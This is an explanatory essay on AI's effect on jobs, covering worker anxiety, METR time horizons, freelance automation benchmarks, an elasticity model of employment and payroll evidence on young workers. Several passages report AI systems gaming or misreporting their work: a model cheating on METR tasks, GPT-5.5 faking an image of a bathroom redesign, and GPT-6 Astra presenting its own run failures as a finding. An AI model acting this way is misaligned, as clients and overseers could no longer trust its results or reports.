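In Gallup's data, workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were about six to seven percentage points less likely to fear losing their job to technology. The difference was concentrated among frequent AI users. Makridis reports that the link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller among workers who gave the highest rating for respect, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt their organisation cared about them. His working paper gives a reduction of up to 9.0 points for the latter group, so the exact figure seems to depend on the statistical model.

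These effects are large. The working paper estimates that frequent use is associated with about six points more fear in its most demanding model that includes respect. If that model is comparable with the one behind the 6.8-point figure, frequent use hardly raises fear among the workers who feel most respected.

Makridis followed the same workers over time, so the result can't be explained by some people simply being more anxious than others. But changes at work could still affect both answers. A company that plans to cut jobs may start treating people worse, and a worker whom the company wants to keep may feel both respected and safe. In either case, the worker's level of fear would be a sensible response to her situation, and better treatment from her manager wouldn't make her job safer. Gallup also has a consulting business, which gives it an interest in the finding that management matters.

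Even so, employers can give workers information they lack. A bookkeeper who hears that AI will shorten the monthly accounts has to guess about her future unless her employer also commits to moving her to other work. Many employers seem to offer little help of this kind. *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (Reese, 2026) reports a US survey by Jobs for the Future, which found that worry was rising while employers were failing to prepare staff with training or guidance.

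### What fear does before anyone loses a job

Gallup compared the same workers when they thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear and when they had no such concern. When they were worried, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower, equivalent to a fall from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Burnout was 0.18 standard deviations higher, job satisfaction was 0.19 lower, and workers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. The cause could run in either direction, since an exhausted worker may come to see her job as less secure.

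*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites research by Zheng and Zhang in which employees who believed AI could replace them were more emotionally exhausted, partly because work interfered more with family time. Some clinical researchers have proposed the name "artificial intelligence replacement dysfunction", which is not a formal diagnosis, for a mixture of anxiety and depression that includes fear of job loss and feelings of worthlessness.

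Fear of AI may also make people less attached to their jobs. Jacobs asked workers in four countries what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income in order to quit, starting at 60% and rising in steps to 120%. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat from AI, the share they required fell by two to four percentage points. The choice was hypothetical, and Jacobs warns that general pessimism could explain both the perceived threat and the willingness to quit for less. A guaranteed income is also more attractive to someone who doubts that her salary will last, so she might accept less without caring less about her work.

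The effect of this fear on spending is inferred from older studies, in which people who expected to lose their jobs changed their spending before it happened. Hartley and colleagues cite these studies to argue that fear of AI could have real economic costs even if it proves mistaken. But the studies concern the risk of layoff in general. A worker who expects her factory to close next month may well cut her spending more than one who thinks AI might take her job within two years.

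Workers may also hide how much time AI saves them. Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, cites a survey of 6,000 people by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. Among those who said AI helped them do more and better work, 36% hid how much it helped. Trattner argues that they fear looking replaceable, and compares them with factory workers a century ago who slowed down because employers cut pay per piece when output rose. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, more than half of the people who used AI at work worried that using it for important tasks would make them look replaceable. The surveys found both the hiding and the worry, but Trattner is inferring that the worry causes the hiding.

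Workers may hide their use of AI even when they don't expect it to replace them. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US remote workers to sort images using AI recommendations, and a good report from an evaluator could earn them more work. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job less well. They feared that heavy reliance would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. The 36% probably includes people with both motives.

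Concern about displacement can also affect the people who decide whether a team uses AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the US and the UK to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, a video about its potential to displace workers, or a placebo video. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence here, but the study measured what managers said they would do just after watching a video. Their employers might overrule them, and the video's effect might fade within a week.

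## How quickly could AI take over the tasks people do?

Whether workers are right to be afraid depends partly on how fast AI is learning to do their work. In March 2024, a leading model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. By autumn 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take about a working week. AI has made much less progress on paid freelance work. In mid-2026, the best model tested completed fewer than one in six projects to a standard that a client would accept.

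### How METR measures a time horizon

The figures in minutes and weeks are time horizons, a measure the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it run programs and work through many steps by itself, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

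p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and on 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore more useful than it sounds, because an employer who can tell these groups apart can hand over the first with some confidence.

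### From 12 hours to a working week

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that this task length doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a similar doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

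If the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches H hours after 4 × log₂(H/12) months. The table also shows results for the older, slower rate.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 7 months (September 2026) | 12 months (February 2027) |
| Working month (160 hours) | 3.7 | 15 months (May 2027) | 26 months (April 2028) |
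| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months (August 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |

Even at the slower rate, models would reach year-long tasks well within the ten years many workers have in mind when they worry about their jobs. But the dates are for software and similar technical tasks, at a 50% success rate, and depend on growth continuing at a steady rate.

So far the faster rate has held. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements using a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI released the model in September, the month in which doubling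 every four months would bring the horizon to 40 hours. The agreement is partly luck, because the 12-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

Some informed people expected slower progress. The median forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and the post argued that this spending couldn't keep growing as fast once it made up a sizeable share of the total. Growth may still slow, but the November figures show no sign of it.

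### How reliable are the horizons?

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. In June 2026, METR couldn't give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success.

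Choices in the analysis also change the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times, which METR treats as exact even where few people attempted a task or nobody finished it. Plausible systematic errors in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast dates by less than five months in either direction.

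A more serious objection is that doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This fits Anthropic's figures, which show its models' horizon doubling about 4.5 times in the year to March 2025, when they passed through the easy range, and three times in the following year. The current rate of one doubling every four months therefore doesn't depend on the easy range.

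### Tests built from paid work

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone, and a tree-care company needed a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover.

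The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and count the project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. This standard is demanding, since a real client might accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) first reported results in October 2025, when the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 automated 15.8% (38 of 240), Claude Opus 4.8 automated 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 automated 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1% for Fable 5 in July 2026, based on an earlier version of the results.

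Some of the increase came from the agents' improved setup rather than from the models themselves. The researchers gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. The improvement is still real, because companies can do the same.

The best model's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16% of projects in nine months, a roughly sevenfold increase in the odds of success (from about 1:39 to about 3:16). Another increase of that size in the odds would take the best model to nearly 60% by spring 2027. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and nobody had published a score for the newest models. Still, after such a rise, a rate of 16% shouldn't reassure freelancers much.

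OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on office work such as reports, legal documents and spreadsheets. Experts from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that score higher on GDPval to be more useful in practice. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do all the work of a profession.

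To test AI models on something closer to a real job, the research organisation Epoch AI gave them work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

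A task can get a high score and still fail, as a mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. In a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the summary could have published a false result.

Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and staff have partly automated that step in their own work. The remaining tasks were still too hard a month later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, and none met the standard for employees.

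### Does progress in coding carry over to other work?

Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on both METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index. Its 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks means it should complete about half of all technical tasks that take a person 11.5 hours, the median length of a project in the Remote Labor Index. It automated 4.2% of the projects in that index. The two tests define success differently, but a gap this large suggests that much of a model's ability on METR's tasks doesn't transfer to freelance design, audio and video work.

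Time horizons don't fit the freelance projects, because the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So a horizon of one working month in 2027 wouldn't mean that AI could do every month-long project on a computer.

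The difference probably comes from how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for a program or a proof. It is harder to use when success is not clearly defined or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

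METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are unusual, but managers, teachers and lawyers also spend much of their time on questions with no established right answer.

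Companies' own records show an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September had an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

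The twelve-minute estimate may be too low. Some requests at work are impossible because a file is missing or the goal makes no sense, and if these make up more than a fifth of the total, no model can reach an 80% success rate at any task length. The longer horizons are also estimated from Epoch's capability index rather than measured directly. But only a very large error would account for the whole gap.

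If AI's performance on real work merely lagged behind its performance on tests, the delay would be quite short. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at one doubling every four months, or just over four years at one every seven months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, which is probably the most important uncertainty for anyone predicting which tasks AI will do in ten years.

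Progress outside coding is nonetheless fast. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels, and the freelance results improved more than sixfold within a year. The evidence supports a long delay between coding and other computer work better than a permanent barrier.

### The case for a fast takeover

Earlier automation usually needed a different machine for each kind of work. One language model can do part of the work of a programmer, a paralegal and a travel agent, so a single improvement can affect many occupations at once. Skill with ordinary computer programs is useful in almost any office job, and the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark tests how well models operate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on the benchmark, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

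Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the newest models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. This is an informed impression from extensive use of one model before its release, not a measurement. He also says the remaining gaps are harder to pin down than the simple errors of earlier models.

Agents can also work in teams. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, several Claude agents worked in parallel on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, proposing experiments and sharing results. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The computing cost about $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour, which is less than many professionals earn. But the researchers had chosen a problem with a clear score,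 and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

AI that costs little per hour can still cost a lot per usable result. Fable 5 had up to $150 to spend on each project in the Remote Labor Index. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, almost five times the median freelance price. At a success rate of 80%, each acceptable project would cost less than $190. Better reliability can therefore make AI cheaper than a freelancer even if computing prices stay the same.

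People may also hand over more work as the products change. In Anthropic's usage data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, an agent that works directly with a user's files, the median session for the same kind of output had one human prompt. Claude Code users are probably more comfortable delegating, but the difference suggests that people may not keep the habits they formed with chatbots.

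AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI already accelerates research there. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

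### The case for a slow takeover

Much of what workers know isn't written down. A payroll clerk may know that one client always forgets to report overtime and that another gets upset if she emails instead of phoning. METR designed its tasks to leave out this kind of knowledge, giving the person and the agent nearly the same instructions. It therefore compares its human testers to a new hire or an outside contractor, so an eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take such a person eight hours, not an experienced employee. Companies can record more of what their staff know, but they would first have to learn it from employees, and those who fear replacement have little reason to help.

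Someone also has to check the results, which is hard when there is no clear right answer. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched theirs. It then scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and the evaluator had to open the 3D model to see that the picture didn't match it. A client without the right software could easily miss that.

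Highly paid work seems to need more human involvement even when people use AI for it. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations as in those about tasks from the lowest-paid group, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic suggests this looks more like AI assisting people than displacing them. The pattern could change as models need less correction.

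Physical work is an even clearer limit. Mollick's comparison with human experts excludes tasks involving the physical world or other people, and he notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. AI may write a nurse's notes, but she still has to turn patients in bed. Better language models would help with that only indirectly, unless robots also improved.

Responsibility for mistakes gives employers another reason to keep people. A structural engineer who signs off a bridge can lose her licence if it fails, and the law or an insurer may require her signature long after software can do all the calculations. But this requirement protects only the job of the person who signs. If she can check five times as many designs with AI, her firm may need fewer engineers.

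Many companies are also slow to change how they work, and there may not be enough computing power if they all want it at once. Anthropic says that shortages of chips and electricity could stall progress, and that larger models and more data may not produce good judgment, but it considers a stall unlikely.

Slow adoption so far is weak evidence that adoption will stay slow. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI has had less economic effect than its test scores imply because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the parts that fall short. When a model gets good enough at a task, as happened with Epoch's charts, the employer can hand the task over almost immediately. A company might see little benefit for years and then automate several tasks in a few months.

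The evidence suggests that AI could take over most well-defined, easily checked computer tasks within a few years. Work that depends on local knowledge or hard-to-check judgment will probably take longer, but at the present rate of progress AI could still take it over within ten years. Physical work is the hardest to predict from these tests, because none of them measures it.

### From tasks to employment

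Even if AI can fully do most of a job's tasks, we can't tell from that alone how many people will lose their jobs. Suppose an animator needs five days to make a short advertisement, and AI takes over four days of that work at no cost. She can now make five advertisements a week instead of one.

If competition then pushes the price down to a fifth of its earlier level, the rise in sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant, sales are multiplied by 5^e. Each animator now produces five times as much, so the number of animators needed is multiplied by 5^e / 5, or 5^(e − 1).

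| Elasticity (e) | Advertisements sold | Animators employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | down 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | down 55% |
| 1 | 5 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as many | up 124% |

The same technology can therefore eliminate more than half of the jobs in one occupation and more than double them in another. Demand for animation might be very elastic, because many small businesses want an animated advertisement but can't afford one. Demand for annual audits probably isn't, since few companies would buy a second audit because the price had fallen.

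The example is too optimistic because it assumes that the price consists entirely of the animator's time. If her time makes up only half of the price, and the rest covers costs such as office rent and sales staff, AI cuts the price by 40% instead of 80%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise to 2.15 times their old level while each animator produces five times as much, so employment falls by 57%. The elasticity would have to be about 3.2 to keep all the animators employed. Sales also rise less if the company keeps part of the savings as profit instead of lowering its price.

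The example is too pessimistic in that it leaves out the time someone may have to spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes a quarter of the time that the automated tasks used to take, the animator spends one day on checking and one on her remaining tasks. Her output then rises to 2.5 times its original level instead of five times, and at an elasticity of 0.5 employment falls by 37% instead of 55%. The example also leaves out new tasks, such as making a different version of an advertisement for each town, which could create more work for animators.

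The formula doesn't cover pay or who gets the jobs. Both depend partly on whether the remaining tasks are the difficult ones, as Autor and Thompson found for accounting and inventory clerks. If the last day's work requires an experienced art director, total employment could rise while junior animators lose their jobs. The formula also leaves out timing. AI might take over the tasks within a year, but small businesses might take five years to get used to buying animation, which is longer than an animator can go without a salary.

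Employment growth can reverse when AI takes over the last tasks. With a demand elasticity of 1.5 and no costs besides labor, employment is 2.2 times its old level when AI does 80% of the work and 4.5 times when it does 95%, but falls to zero when it does 100%. An occupation could therefore be growing quickly, with employers complaining that they can't find enough staff, shortly before AI displaces everyone in it.

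## Has AI begun to cost people their jobs?

By late 2026, economists had found no widespread job loss from AI. They had found fewer young people working in the occupations most exposed to it, and they disagreed about whether AI was the reason.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Economists can't observe how many copywriters would have jobs if chatbots didn't exist, so they compare occupations that AI affects a lot with occupations it affects little, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suppose copywriting and roofing jobs both grew by 3% a year before the release, and afterwards roofing jobs kept growing by 3% while copywriting jobs grew by 1%. The estimate would then be that AI reduced the growth of copywriting jobs by two percentage points a year.

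Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that hits both occupations equally, such as a general slowdown. The result is misleading if something else hit copywriters harder at about the same time, and the method can't detect an effect that spreads evenly across all occupations.

Hartley and colleagues applied the method to 85 groups of US occupations. Instead of sorting them into exposed and unexposed, they used each group's theoretical exposure as a dose and estimated

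y = a + d + b × (exposure × after)

where y is an outcome for one occupation group in one month, a is a constant for each group, d is a constant for each month, and "after" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The number b shows how much more the outcome changed where exposure was higher. To make b easier to interpret, they converted exposure into the share of workers they would expect to use AI. Ten points more predicted use corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 on the exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

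| Effect of 10 points more predicted AI use | Best estimate | Largest harm within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | 2.7% fewer | about 8% fewer |
| Workers becoming unemployed each month | 0.14 points more | about 0.37 points more |
| Workers leaving the labour force each month | 0.03 points more | about 0.17 points more |

None of these estimates differs significantly from zero. Hartley and colleagues conclude that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. That conclusion is fair for mass layoffs, but the intervals are wide enough to include real harm. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so an extra 0.37 percentage points a month would raise the rate by a third and add up to almost 9% of workers over two years.

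Hartley and colleagues did find a significant effect when they replaced theoretical exposure with Anthropic's observed exposure: job adverts fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted use. The researchers distrust this result because companies may turn to AI when they already need to cut costs, which is a good reason for caution. But if the 2023 theoretical scores are a poor guide to where AI is useful now, using them would understate a real effect.

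### Employers that use AI and employers that don't

Another approach is to compare employers that have adopted AI with those that haven't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this in Denmark, linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. It covers 11 occupations in which AI should have an early effect, including software development, customer support, accounting and journalism.

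Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had made no measurable difference to workers' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. This was true even of daily users. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff at about the same rate as others. This may be partly because workers spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job, as 85% of users said they did. Some also had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

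Denmark is a good place to look for job losses, since its employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones. But the records end in December 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now. Comparing employers can also hide losses. If a translation agency that uses AI takes clients from one that doesn't, the second agency may lay off translators, and AI will appear to protect jobs.

A larger American study found that employers who spent more on AI grew faster. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, the financial services company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs examined nearly 22,000 firms. Those that spent most on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. However, they spent an average of only $33 a month per employee. That seems too little to explain so much growth, and firms that are expanding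 anyway probably buy more software.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown by 10% too (89% of its starting level rather than 110%). In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

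Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The decline among young workers in exposed occupations came mostly from employers hiring fewer of them. Young workers left or lost jobs in those occupations less often than before, so little of the decline came from people losing jobs they already had.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate automated from augmented use. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Augmented use had no significant link with young people's employment, but where it was common, employment grew slightly faster among workers aged 41 to 49. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing juniors who do routine work and helping people with more experience.

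The size of the decline is much less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, according to ADP's records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and may have been zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

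ADP's clients in the study are also larger than the average firm, and few have under ten employees. Some young people may have found work at small firms that the records don't cover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy and don't claim that AI caused all of the decline.

### What else could explain it?

Several other changes affected the same young workers at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three of these changes by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. For this test, they used firms with records going back to 2018.

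| Compared occupations were similar in | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists argue that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level workers fared so much worse. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and entry-level workers have kept falling further behind since rates stabilised and began to fall. The economists' measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects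 goods-producing industries, so it may describe office work poorly.

Remote work is a more serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of hiring. It makes junior staff harder to supervise and train, which gives employers a reason to prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, analysed separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the two were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

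The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to nearly the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom, and the rank correlation across occupations is 0.77. Lambert and Schindler have one finding that partly avoids this problem. Among firms and regions with a similar mix of occupations, those that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

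Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as ADP's records allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data or from the definition of "junior". Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age, while Lambert and Schindler define it by the position and the worker's history, so a 35-year-old starting over as a programmer counts as junior only for Lambert and Schindler.

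Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the estimate most. Graduates may have fared worse because the pandemic disrupted their studies, a cause unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's own effect. The gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, so disrupted studies can't explain all of it.

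No explanation fits the timing neatly. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall may just be the end of a pandemic boom. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release, when the gains from the boom had already disappeared.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites research that found a decline among young workers in Sweden, and a German study in which the link with AI was not significant after accounting for remote work and the recession. In data from 110 economies, job adverts fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

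AI probably explains some of the American decline, though its share could be well under half. Employment fell more in jobs where AI is used to automate tasks than in jobs where it is used to help workers do them, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously cause that difference. The best reason to doubt that AI played any part is the evidence from Denmark, where young people's employment also fell in exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots.

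### The job market in late 2026

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's report on the same figures. But employers were laying off very few people. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports 1.6 million layoffs in September, or 1% of payrolls, and adds that the four-week average of new unemployment claims had fallen to its lowest level on record.

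Hiring is also slow, so people with jobs tend to keep them while people without jobs struggle to find one. This is another possible explanation, besides AI, for young workers' difficulties, since any hiring slowdown hurts people looking for a first job most. It doesn't explain why young workers in occupations exposed to AI do worse than others of the same age, unless they depend more on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where dependence on new hiring should differ less.

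Economists at Goldman Sachs think AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In June, they estimated the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month. By late October, they thought the effect had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). They also found that workers aged 35 and over were suffering most from AI layoffs (Lichtenberg, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, 2026). Young people may be missing out on jobs while older people have more trouble replacing the ones they lose.

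AI also creates work. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if it had followed its normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit a graphic designer who has been laid off.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of all layoffs at September's rate.

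The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI varies too much to be a good measure of AI's effect on jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and companies may also have changed the reasons they give. Economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the most common reason given for the year's cuts.

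Companies have several motives for exaggerating AI's part in job cuts. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI rather than to replace them with it. If a company dismisses 500 programmers to pay for a data centre and then writes less software, the programmers have lost their jobs because of AI, but AI is not doing their work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for the jobs was going to AI whether or not AI could do them.

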